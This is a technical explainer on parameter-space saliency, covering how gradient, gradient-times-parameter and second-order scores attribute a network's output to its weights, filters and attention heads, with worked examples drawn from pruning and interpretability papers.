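# Parameter-space saliency: attributing a neural network's output to its weights and sub-models

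## From saliency over inputs to saliency over weights

Parameter-space saliency methods identify which parts of a neural network matter to a particular output. Given one input, such as a photograph that the network gets wrong, they score each weight, or each group of weights, by how strongly the output responds to it. The older and better-known saliency maps score the input instead, colouring the pixels of the photograph by their influence on the output. The two kinds of method share almost all of their mathematics, but a weight's score is harder to interpret correctly than a pixel's.

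A neural network's output depends on its input $x$ and its parameters $\theta$. The parameters are the weights, which multiply the values passing through the network, and the biases, which shift them. For an image classifier, the output $f(x;\theta)$ is a list of scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss $L(x,y;\theta)$, which is large when the output is far from the correct answer $y$ and small when it is close.

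Training and saliency both use the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes and everything else stays fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. This estimate is only good for small changes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. Training repeatedly uses them to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

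Few people want to read parameters one at a time, so most methods work with sub-models. A sub-model is any part of a network defined by a set of its parameters or, more abstractly, by a direction in parameter space. A whole layer is a sub-model, but the usual example in image networks is the convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image and that responds strongly wherever the local pattern matches it. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the usual example is the attention head, a set of weight matrices that determines, for each word, which other words to draw information from and what to pass on. Some language models also contain experts, which are parallel blocks within a layer, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each word.

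### Saliency over pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the input saliency map its standard form. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. Here the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of how much the pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the derivatives

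$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the colour channels), so it is the same size as the original image. A small change to a bright pixel affects the score more than the same change to a dark one.

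Simonyan and colleagues expected the most salient pixels to fall on the object, and tested this by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They used the most salient 5% of pixels to model the object's colours and the least salient 30% to model the background's, ran a standard colour segmentation, and drew a box around the resulting object region. Their error rate was 46.4%, with five guesses allowed per image. Although the winner's was much lower, at 29.9%, the result is rather good for a network trained only on class labels. Some of the accuracy came from the segmentation, which they added because the saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

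A slower approach is to hide portions of an image and record how the classifier's output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). In the teaching text *Salience Maps* (2024), Bau recounts that the label "Pomeranian" turned out to depend on the dog's face. Bau also notes that the method takes hundreds of runs for a single image, and that there is no good reason to use a grey square rather than a circle or a blur. Bau warns about gradient-based maps too, citing a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the top-layer weights of trained networks. The networks could no longer classify anything, but some of the maps looked nearly the same as before, so those maps can hardly explain what the weights do.

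### The same backward pass, with the weights in view

Simonyan and colleagues also used gradients to generate images that maximise a class score. They noted that this is close to training, since both use backpropagation, but they changed the image instead of the weights. One can also keep both fixed and compute the derivatives with respect to the weights.

A single layer shows why this costs almost nothing extra. Unit $i$ receives activations $z_j$ from the layer below and forms the weighted sum $a_i = \sum_j w_{ij} z_j$. Backpropagation supplies the derivative of the loss with respect to that sum, $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial a_i$. From there,

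$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i \delta_i w_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_i z_j.$$

Multiplying $\delta_i$ by the weights carries the calculation further back, until it reaches the pixels. Multiplying $\delta_i$ by an incoming activation instead gives the derivative with respect to the weight on that connection. In the linear classifier, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is the pixel's weight, which is the same for every image, while the derivative with respect to that weight is the pixel's value, which differs from image to image. The best-known parameter-space method, from *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), uses weight derivatives like these to look for the filters responsible for a misclassification.

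Weight scores differ in meaning from pixel scores because a pixel belongs to one image, whereas every image passes through the same weights. A weight with a large derivative on one photograph may have a large derivative on all of them, in which case the score reveals little about that photograph. Weight scores therefore need to be compared across inputs, while pixel scores do not. A network may also use the same weight many times on a single input. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, around 1990) describes a digit-reading network in which 2,578 parameters controlled 100,000 connections. The derivative for such a shared weight is a sum over every place where the network uses it.

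The digit network's table of second derivatives had about 6.5 million entries, one for each pair of parameters, and Le Cun and colleagues kept only the diagonal. That network was tiny compared with current image classifiers, which have millions of parameters, and language models, which have billions. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Weight scores also usually can't be laid over a recognizable picture. Anyone can look at a heat map over a photograph and see that the bright patch is an ear, but a weight's position in a list doesn't show what the weight does. First-layer filters are a partial exception because they act directly on pixels and can be displayed as small images. We have to interpret weight scores in other ways, for instance by altering the weight and observing what changes, or by finding which other inputs produce similar scores.

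Parameter scores also need grouping. Levin and colleagues average them over each convolutional filter because earlier work had found filters that specialise in edges, shapes and textures, a role nobody would claim for a single weight. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez warn that positive and negative scores in one group may cancel, so a filter with strong opposing effects can look inert. They also insist on distinguishing between scoring parameters and scoring activations. An activation, unlike a parameter, is a transformed version of the input, so methods designed for pixels carry over to it directly. Payne and colleagues point out that some methods that appear to score a network's neurons actually add up scores for the activations that flow into them.

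### Sensitivity and contribution

So far, "matters to the output" has had two meanings. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a part changed slightly, and the gradient measures it. Contribution is how much of the output would be lost if the part were absent.

Suppose a cup of tea contains no lemon and so much sugar that some lies undissolved at the bottom. Another spoonful of sugar won't make the tea sweeter, but a few drops of lemon juice will change its taste. The taste is therefore sensitive to lemon and not to sugar, even though sugar is a large part of why the tea tastes as it does and lemon plays no part.

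*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, gives a mathematical example of the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Let $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$, with both variables at zero. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is 1 and the derivative with respect to $X_2$ is 0, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But the output equals 1, and all of it comes from the cosine term. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. The contribution of $X_2$ depends on what "absent" means. Deleting the cosine term lowers the output to 0, but setting $X_2$ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero.

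*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example in which the derivative misses an input's contribution. The network is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, even though increasing $x$ is what raised the output to 1.

The opposite mistake also occurs with real images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would probably raise the "rooster" score, even though the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that sensitivity analysis of a car detector explains what makes an image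 "more/less a car" rather than what makes it a car. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes a similar distinction between gradient methods, which measure local sensitivity, and methods that split a prediction into additive contributions.

All of this also applies to weights. A weight of zero that multiplies a large activation can have a large derivative, even though deleting it changes nothing. If a unit is on the flat part of its activation function, a weight feeding it can have a derivative of zero even though that weight helped put the unit there.

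Contribution is also less well defined than sensitivity. Once we choose an output and an input, the sensitivity to a weight is a definite number. A contribution also depends on what replaces the missing part (zero, an average value, something else) and on how we divide effects that several parts produce jointly. Suppose two filters detect the same edge and either one is enough. Ablating one of them, usually by setting its parameters to zero, leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both ruins it. Whether each filter contributed nothing or half depends on the rule we adopt, and no further experiment will settle it. Some rules require the contributions to add up to the output, or to its difference from a stated baseline, a property called completeness. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores a language model's weights as well as its activations, is not complete.

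### Where the word "saliency" came from

The term "saliency map" was first used in work on vision. *Selecting one Among the Many* (Koch and Ullman, 1984) proposed a model of attention in which separate maps for features such as colour, orientation and movement feed into one "saliency map" of how conspicuous each location in a scene is. A red blob scores higher among green blobs than among other red ones. The model includes a network, but saliency is a property of the scene, and the aim was not to explain a trained network's output.

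Scores for the weights of trained networks predate scores for input pixels. They were developed for pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and, ideally, better on new data. *Skeletonization*, by Mozer and Smolensky, defines the "relevance" of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. This measures the unit's contribution, but computing it takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore imagined a gate on each unit's output, set to 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and approximated the contribution with a sensitivity, the negative derivative of the error with respect to the gate.

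Mozer and Smolensky tested this estimate on a network in which one hidden unit had learned a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and another had learned the single exception. With a linear error, the estimated relevances were 1.49 and 0.17, which correctly ranked the rule unit higher. With the usual squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which reversed the order. The derivative of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, so the rule unit looked unimportant. They therefore trained with squared error and measured relevance with linear error.

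Le Cun and colleagues, writing slightly later, applied the word "saliency" to single weights and also defined it by deletion. Low-saliency parameters are "those whose deletion will have the least effect on the training error". They used second derivatives because, once training has converged, the error is at a minimum and its gradient with respect to every weight is zero, so a gradient score would rank all weights as equally unimportant. Deleting weights in order of this saliency raised the error far less than deleting the smallest weights first. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 parameters, roughly 60% of the total, with almost no loss of performance. The sum of the individual saliencies predicted the increase in error well for the first 800 or so deletions. After that it became inaccurate, partly because it left out interactions between the deleted weights, a problem similar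 to that of the two edge filters.

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) applied the word "saliency" to inputs in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, citing *Optimal Brain Damage* for the term, 18 years before Simonyan and colleagues. One of their networks predicted the frequency of people's eye movements from brain scans. They defined the saliency of a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) as the change in the network's loss after removing that voxel, and the largest salient cluster lay in the visual cortex. They also compared actual removal with a first-order estimate, the derivative multiplied by the size of the change in the input. With 34,863 voxels the two maps looked almost identical, but the estimate got worse as the number of voxels fell. This makes sense because removing a tiny part of the whole is a small change, and derivatives describe the effects of small changes.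 A filter or an attention head can be a much larger share of its network, so the estimate needs to be checked against actual removal in those cases.

By 2013, Simonyan and colleagues were using "saliency" to mean the size of a derivative, and the definition no longer involved deletion. Levin and colleagues later applied this newer meaning to weights. The "saliency of a weight" therefore has two meanings in the literature. In papers on pruning, it is usually the increase in loss from deleting the weight, while in work that follows Levin and colleagues, it measures how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the weight.

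## Scoring one weight, then a whole sub-model

A third score, the parameter multiplied by its derivative, lies between the size of the derivative and the predicted cost of deletion. A network with four weights is enough to compare all three. It passes a single number $x$ to two ReLU neurons and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$f = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $v_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 1$ and $v_2 = -1$. Neuron 1 adds 6 to the output and neuron 2 takes away 1, so $f = 5$. Both neurons receive a positive input, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so each neuron contributes $v_i w_i x$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to either of its weights is the product of the other two factors.

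| Weight | Value | Derivative of $f$ | Value × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $v_1$ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $w_2$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $v_2$ | −1 | 1 | −1 |

### Three formulas for one weight

The absolute gradient is

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

The score measures how fast the loss changes when we add a small fixed amount to the parameter. Levin and colleagues take a large score to mean that the parameter is badly set for this input, since nudging it in the right direction would lower the loss. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which direction that is. If we use the output in place of the loss, as in the table, $w_1$ scores 3, $v_1$ scores 2 and neuron 2's weights score 1 each.

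Deleting a parameter is a much bigger change than a nudge. A Taylor series expresses the loss after any change $\delta$ in terms of derivatives at the current parameters:

$$L(\theta+\delta) = L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \frac12\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the first derivative with respect to parameter $i$, and $h_{ij}$ is an entry in the table of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Setting parameter $i$ to zero means choosing $\delta_i = -\theta_i$ and leaving everything else alone, which gives

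$$\Delta L_i \approx -\theta_i g_i + \frac12 h_{ii}\theta_i^2.$$

The first term, up to its sign, is the gradient-times-parameter score $\theta_i g_i$. Unlike the absolute gradient, it is always zero for a weight of zero, which is correct for a measure of deletion because deleting that weight changes nothing. Papers treat the sign differently. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) keep the minus sign in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, so a positive score predicts that deletion will raise the loss. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) square the score in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* to keep any part whose removal would change the loss much in either direction.

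Le Cun and colleagues kept the second term instead, since they assumed converged training, where every $g_i$ is zero. They dropped every $h_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ and, by assuming that the loss is close to quadratic, all the higher terms. The result is the Optimal Brain Damage score

$$s_i = \frac12 h_{ii}\theta_i^2.$$

A backward pass much like the usual one computes the second derivatives. If a weight multiplies the activation $z_j$ and feeds the sum $a_i$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $z_j^2\,\partial^2 L/\partial a_i^2$. Computing all of them therefore takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

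Suppose the example network has the loss $L = \frac12(f-5)^2$, so its output is exactly on target. All four first derivatives of the loss are then zero, and so are both scores that depend on them. The second derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $3^2 = 9$, however, so its Optimal Brain Damage score is $\frac12 \times 9 \times 2^2 = 18$. This is exactly right, since deleting $w_1$ drops the output to −1 and raises the loss from 0 to 18. The score of 0.5 for $w_2$ is also right. But deleting both weights gives an output of 0 and a loss of 12.5, while the two scores add up to 18.5. The difference of −6 is the omitted cross term, $h_{12}w_1w_2$. It is negative because the neurons' contributions to the output have opposite signs, so deleting both weights raises the loss less than the separate scores predict.

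*Second order derivatives for network pruning* criticizes this omission and proposes Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the full Hessian $H$. It scores a parameter by $\theta_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, which estimates the rise in loss after the parameter is deleted and the remaining ones are adjusted to compensate. Including this adjustment makes sense for pruning, where the aim is a smaller network that works, but less sense for explaining an output, because the unadjusted parameters produced that output.

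The assumption that training has converged is a bigger problem for explanation. It concerns the average loss over the training set, but a network that misclassifies a photograph usually has a large gradient on that photograph. We therefore can't drop the first-order term, but relying on it alone is also risky. Suppose the target in the example is 4 instead of 5. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is now 3, so the first-order estimate is that deleting $w_1$ lowers the loss by 6. Deleting it actually raises the loss by 12, from 0.5 to 12.5. The output is slightly too high, so reducing $w_1$ a little helps, but removing it takes the output far below the target. Scoring the output instead of the loss avoids the error here, because $f$ decreases linearly as $w_1$ shrinks to zero. Mozer and Smolensky switched to a linear error for a similar reason.

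Second derivatives are not a safe substitute either. They can't be negative at a minimum of the loss, but Molchanov and colleagues found that some are negative in real trained networks. They pruned a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and compared each score's ranking of the filters with the ranking found by actually removing filters. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Optimal Brain Damage reached about 0.90 when they squared its scores. It pruned badly when they kept the signs, because filters with large negative scores ranked lowest and were removed first.

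### Putting a gate on a sub-model

Mozer and Smolensky's gate was on a unit's output. Putting a gate on the parameters themselves extends the idea to any sub-model. Choose a set of parameters $S$ and multiply all of them by the same number $g$. At $g = 1$ the network is unchanged, and at $g = 0$ the sub-model is gone. As $g$ changes, each parameter $g\theta_i$ changes at the rate $\theta_i$, so the chain rule gives

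$$\left.\frac{dL}{dg}\right|_{g=1} = \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

This is the sum of the gradient-times-parameter scores in $S$, and it equals the slope of the loss with respect to $g$ at $g = 1$. Ablation measures the full change in loss between $g = 1$ and $g = 0$. The two agree if the loss is linear in $g$ between those values.

In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) gave every weight its own gate in order to prune networks before training them. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the gates. The size of each derivative is the absolute gradient-times-parameter score, $|\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i|$, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows. Lee and colleagues divide these scores by their sum over all weights so that they add up to 1. They warn against confusing a gate's derivative with the ordinary gradient,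 because the first measures the effect of changing a weight by a percentage and the second measures the effect of adding a fixed amount.

In the example, a gate $g$ on $w_1$ alone makes the output $6g - 1$. The slope is 6, and removing the neuron lowers the output by 6. A gate on both of neuron 1's weights makes the output $6g^2 - 1$. Removing the neuron still lowers the output by 6, but the slope at $g = 1$ is 12, the sum of the scores of $w_1$ and $v_1$ in the table. This sum counts the neuron twice because the gate acts once in each layer. The double counting also appears in the Taylor series, where the first-order term is −12 and the cross term between $w_1$ and $v_1$, which the score leaves out, is +6.

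A neuron's score should therefore use either its incoming weights or its outgoing weights. Similarly, an attention head has one matrix that computes the values it moves between words and another that writes them to the output. Because these two matrices are multiplied together, adding up scores over both counts the head's output twice.

The position of a gate also matters in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. If we halve a filter's weights before this step, the normalisation undoes the change, so a gate placed there has no effect. In Molchanov and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, a gate after the normalisation ranked the filters of each block's first convolution almost as actual removal did, with a correlation of 0.955, compared with 0.275 for a gate before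 it.

For a gate placed on a channel after the normalisation, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is $\gamma\,\partial L/\partial\gamma + \beta\,\partial L/\partial\beta$. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) proves that, when a ReLU and another convolution follow, this equals the sum of weight times gradient over all the next layer's weights that apply to the channel. So we get the same score for a channel whether we use its two learned numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, or perhaps thousands of weights in the next layer.

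### Why each layer's scores add up to the output

In the table, both layers have scores of 6 and −1, which add up to the output, 5. In every ReLU network without biases, however deep, each layer's scores add up to the output. The proof is short and uses the gate.

Write the network as $f = W_K\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{K-1}\cdots\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x))$, where each $W_l$ is the matrix of weights in one layer. Multiply the whole of $W_l$ by a positive number $g$. Every weighted sum in that layer grows by the factor $g$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(ga) = g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ for positive $g$, the factor passes through the ReLU, then through the next matrix, and so on to the end. The output is therefore $g$ times what it was, and its derivative with respect to $g$ is $f$. By the gate formula, the same derivative is the sum of the layer's gradient-times-parameter scores. Hence

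$$\sum_{i,j}(W_l)_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial (W_l)_{ij}} = f \quad\text{for every layer } l.$$

*Theory IIIb* (2018) uses the same identity in a study of why deep networks generalise. The identity makes the scores complete within each layer, meaning that they add up to the output. Across all $K$ layers they add up to $K$ times the output, which is the same double counting as with neuron 1, on a larger scale.

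*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves a more detailed version. It defines "synaptic saliency" as any score of the form $\theta_i\,\partial R/\partial\theta_i$, where $R$ is a single number computed from the network's output, such as the loss or one class score. Its first result is that the scores of a hidden neuron's incoming parameters, including its bias, have the same sum as the scores of its outgoing parameters.

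For the proof, let neuron $j$ receive the weighted sum $z_j$ and output $\phi(z_j)$. Each incoming weight's score is the activation it multiplies, times the weight, times $\partial R/\partial z_j$. The activations times the weights add up to $z_j$, so the incoming scores add up to $z_j\,\partial R/\partial z_j$. By the same reasoning, the outgoing scores add up to $\phi(z_j)\,\partial R/\partial\phi(z_j)$. The chain rule gives $\partial R/\partial z_j = \phi'(z_j)\,\partial R/\partial\phi(z_j)$, so the two totals are equal whenever $\phi(z) = z\,\phi'(z)$. ReLU satisfies this because its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

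Their second result follows by moving through the network one neuron at a time. Take any set of parameters that cuts every route from input to output, with no parameter to spare. Its scores add up to

$$\sum_c y_c\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial y_c} = \sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_k},$$

where $y$ is the output and $x$ the input. A layer is one such cut. The right-hand side is the total we would get by multiplying each pixel by its derivative, so pixel scores and layer scores divide up the same quantity. If $R$ is the class score, the total is the class score itself. If $R$ is the loss, the total is usually not the loss, so completeness is a reason to score the output.

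Biases complicate this, because a bias adds an amount that doesn't grow with the layers before it. For a simple layered network with biases, Tanaka and colleagues obtain

$$\sum_{i\in W^{[l]}}\theta_i\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_i} + \sum_{m=l}^{K}\;\sum_{i\in b^{[m]}}\theta_i\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_i} = \sum_c y_c\frac{\partial R}{\partial y_c}.$$

The scores of layer $l$'s weights add up to the total only when the bias scores of that layer and every later layer are included. Batch normalisation breaks this rule when it uses the current batch's statistics. The scores of a neuron's incoming weights then sum to zero, because multiplying all those weights by the same factor doesn't change the output. The softmax and normalisation steps in a transformer don't satisfy the condition on $\phi$ either, so the scores in each layer may not add up to the total there.

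Even where completeness holds exactly, a single score can differ from the effect of ablation. Suppose two neurons output 3 and 2, and a third neuron, a ReLU, subtracts the second output from the first to give 1. The first two neurons' scores are 3 and −2, which sum to 1. If we remove the first neuron, the third receives −2 and outputs 0, so its output falls by only 1. The first neuron's score was 3 because the gradient doesn't account for the ReLU switching off partway through the removal.

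### Combining thousands of scores

A filter can contain thousands of weights, and the choice of how to combine their scores can change which filter comes out on top. Here are three invented sub-models:

| Sub-model | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Mean absolute value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two weights, scores 3 and −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| B: two weights, scores 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
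| C: 100 weights, scores of 0.1 each | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

The norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Sub-model C ranks first by either kind of sum and last by the mean and the norm, while A's rank varies from first to last depending on the measure.

Payne and colleagues' warning about cancellation applies to A, whose signed scores sum to 0. If the scores are gradient-times-parameter, the gate derivation shows that this sum is the first-order effect of removing the whole sub-model, so removing A may change nothing. A is still active, because removing either of its weights alone would change the output by about 3. Summing absolute values reveals that activity, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removing the whole sub-model, and the layer sums no longer equal the output.

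Plain gradients call for different reasoning. Their signed sum describes adding the same amount to every weight in the filter, which is rarely of interest. The sum of their absolute values is more useful. Multiplied by a small number $\epsilon$, it gives the largest first-order change in the loss if each weight may move by up to $\epsilon$. The norm does the same if $\epsilon$ limits the length of the whole step instead. Levin and colleagues use the mean,

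$$\bar s_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right|,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the set of parameters in filter $k$ and $|\alpha_k|$ is how many there are. This is the average response per weight, so a filter gains nothing from being large.

The mean doesn't quite match Levin and colleagues' description of high-scoring filters as those whose correction would reduce the loss most, because it doesn't account for the number of weights in a filter. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ that changes only one filter lowers the loss by about $\eta\sum g_i^2$, which grows with the number of weights. If every derivative is 0.01, the step lowers the loss about 72 times as much for a filter with 4,608 weights (a 3 × 3 grid over 512 input channels) as for one with 64 weights, even though both have the same mean. The mean is therefore reasonable for finding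 filters whose weights are unusually responsive, but misleading for finding where a correction would reduce the loss most.

In a bias-free ReLU network, every layer's gradient-times-parameter scores have the same total, so a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights. A weight in a layer of a million parameters scores, on average, a thousandth of what a weight scores in a layer of a thousand. Tanaka and colleagues used this to explain a failure of pruning methods such as the one in *SNIP*. On a 19-layer image network, these methods removed the entire largest layer while other layers still had weights that could be removed, so no signal could pass through the network. They fixed this by removing a few weights at a time and recomputing the scores, typically over 100 rounds. As a layer shrinks, its total is divided among fewer weights, so their scores rise and they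 are less likely to be removed. An explanation that lists the highest-scoring individual weights in the network has the same bias towards small layers.

Pruning studies also average over many inputs, which can cause further cancellation. Molchanov and colleagues compare the squared signed sum, $(\sum_{i}\theta_i g_i)^2$, with the sum of squares, $\sum_{i}(\theta_i g_i)^2$. With gradients averaged over a batch, the squared signed sum had very little correlation with the true effect of removal when the group was large. They attribute this to averaged gradients approaching zero as training converges. They therefore used the sum of squares on filter weights and kept the signed form for gates. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common alternative, which averages each gradient over the data, multiplies it by the weight, and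 only then takes absolute values and adds. Positive and negative gradients from different inputs can still cancel in that version, which can't happen when the score is for a single input.

The grouped scores can predict the effect of ablation fairly well. Molchanov and colleagues set individual filters of ResNet-101 to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images. Across all tested layers, the Spearman correlation between score and measured change was 0.965 for gates after batch normalisation, 0.874 for the sum of squares over filter weights, and 0.587 for the size of the weights alone. Within single layers, the averages were lower for the first two, at 0.870 and 0.740, but higher for weight size, at 0.651. I expect less agreement on a single image, where errors can't average out, but these tests don't measure that.

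Comparisons across layers also depend on how one normalises the scores. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) compares several scores with the results of actual removal in ResNet32, normalising the scores within each layer before merging them into one ranking. Weight size, the first-order Taylor score and Optimal Brain Damage could all correlate well with the results of removal under one normalisation and poorly under another.

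### Rescaling a neuron without changing the network

Suppose neuron 2's weights in the two-neuron network change from $w_2 = 1$, $v_2 = -1$ to $w_2 = 10$, $v_2 = -0.1$. The neuron's output is then ten times larger and its outgoing weight is a tenth of what it was, so the network computes the same function for every $x$. But the derivative with respect to $w_2$ is now −0.1 and the derivative with respect to $v_2$ is 10, so the mean absolute gradient over the neuron's two weights rises from 1 to 5.05. Neuron 1 stays at 2.5 and drops to second place, although it contributes six times as much to the output as neuron 2.

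Any ReLU neuron can be rescaled this way. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the rescaling generally as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that whole layers can be rescaled too, and used this to question another measure that depends on the choice of scale. By choosing a suitable $\lambda$ for each neuron, we can make nearly any neuron rank first by absolute gradient. This is still possible if we score only the incoming weights, as Levin and colleagues do for filters. For example, with $w_2 = 0.1$ and $v_2 = -10$, neuron 2's incoming weight has an absolute gradient of 10, against 3 for neuron 1.

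Rescaling does not change the gradient-times-parameter score. When a weight becomes $\lambda$ times larger, its derivative becomes $\lambda$ times smaller, so their product stays the same. Neuron 2's weights each score −1 under every scaling. The Optimal Brain Damage score doesn't change either, because the second derivative shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^2$ while the squared weight grows by the same factor.

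Scores based on activations can have the same weakness. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of neurons by activation variance, and that multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared norm of its outgoing weights removes the problem.

The absolute gradient is still useful to anyone who plans to change the weights by gradient steps, because it measures how sensitive the output is to the weights as they are stored. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that rescaling also affects gradient descent: in an unbalanced network, an update can make the small weights very large while hardly changing the large ones. For example, with the original weights, one step of size 0.1 in the direction that raises $f$ changes neuron 2's contribution from −1 to −0.81. With the rescaled weights, the same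 step size changes $v_2$ from −0.1 to 0.9 and the contribution from −1 to about 9. The large gradient correctly indicates that the rescaled network is sensitive to changes in $v_2$, but it doesn't imply that neuron 2 contributes more to the output than it did before rescaling.

Standardising each filter's score across a dataset partly fixes the rescaling problem for the filter scores of Levin and colleagues. If rescaling multiplies a filter's score by the same constant on every image, it multiplies the score's average and spread by that constant too, so standardising cancels it. This makes a filter's score on one image comparable with its score on others, but it doesn't make the score a measure of contribution.

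### Sensitivity to relative changes

The immunity to rescaling has a simple explanation, which Datta and colleagues set out in three theorems. They call their version of the score the weight-adjusted gradient, or WAG:

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_i},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The first theorem concerns the logarithm of a parameter's size, $u_i = \log|\theta_i|$, for any parameter that isn't zero. If $u_i$ changes by a small amount, $\theta_i$ changes by that amount times $\theta_i$. By the chain rule,

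$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial u_i} = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_i} = -\mathrm{WAG}_i.$$

Apart from the sign, the gradient-times-parameter score is an ordinary gradient with parameters measured on a logarithmic scale. Rescaling a neuron only adds a constant to some of the logarithms and subtracts it from others. These shifts don't change the derivatives, so the score stays the same.

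The second theorem puts this in terms of percentages. If each parameter changes from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i(1+\epsilon_i)$, with every $\epsilon_i$ small, the loss changes by

$$-\sum_i\epsilon_i\,\mathrm{WAG}_i$$

plus terms of order $\epsilon^2$. In the example, with the output in place of the loss, raising $w_1$ by 1% raises $f$ by 0.06, and raising $w_2$ by 1% lowers it by 0.01. The figure for $w_2$ is the same whether $w_2$ is 1 or 10. The absolute gradient answers the corresponding question about adding 0.01 to each weight, and there the scale does matter.

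The third theorem gives the most damaging combination of relative changes. Let $w$ be the vector of all WAG scores, and fix the total size of the change at $\|\epsilon\| = r$. The first-order increase in loss is at most $r\|w\|$, and the only change that achieves it is proportional to $-w$. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the dot product of two vectors with fixed norms is largest when they point in the same direction. The bound is also a reason to combine gradient-times-parameter scores by their norm, because the norm over a sub-model measures its worst-case response to small relative changes of a given total size.

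Datta and colleagues describe trained language models as "scale-balanced", meaning that training adjusts the parameters' relative sizes to keep the loss low, and that this balance is most fragile at the high-scoring parameters. The theorems can't establish this, because they hold for any smooth function of its parameters, including a network with random weights. The evidence has to come from experiments, and Datta and colleagues report that masking a tiny number of extreme-scoring weights makes language models collapse.

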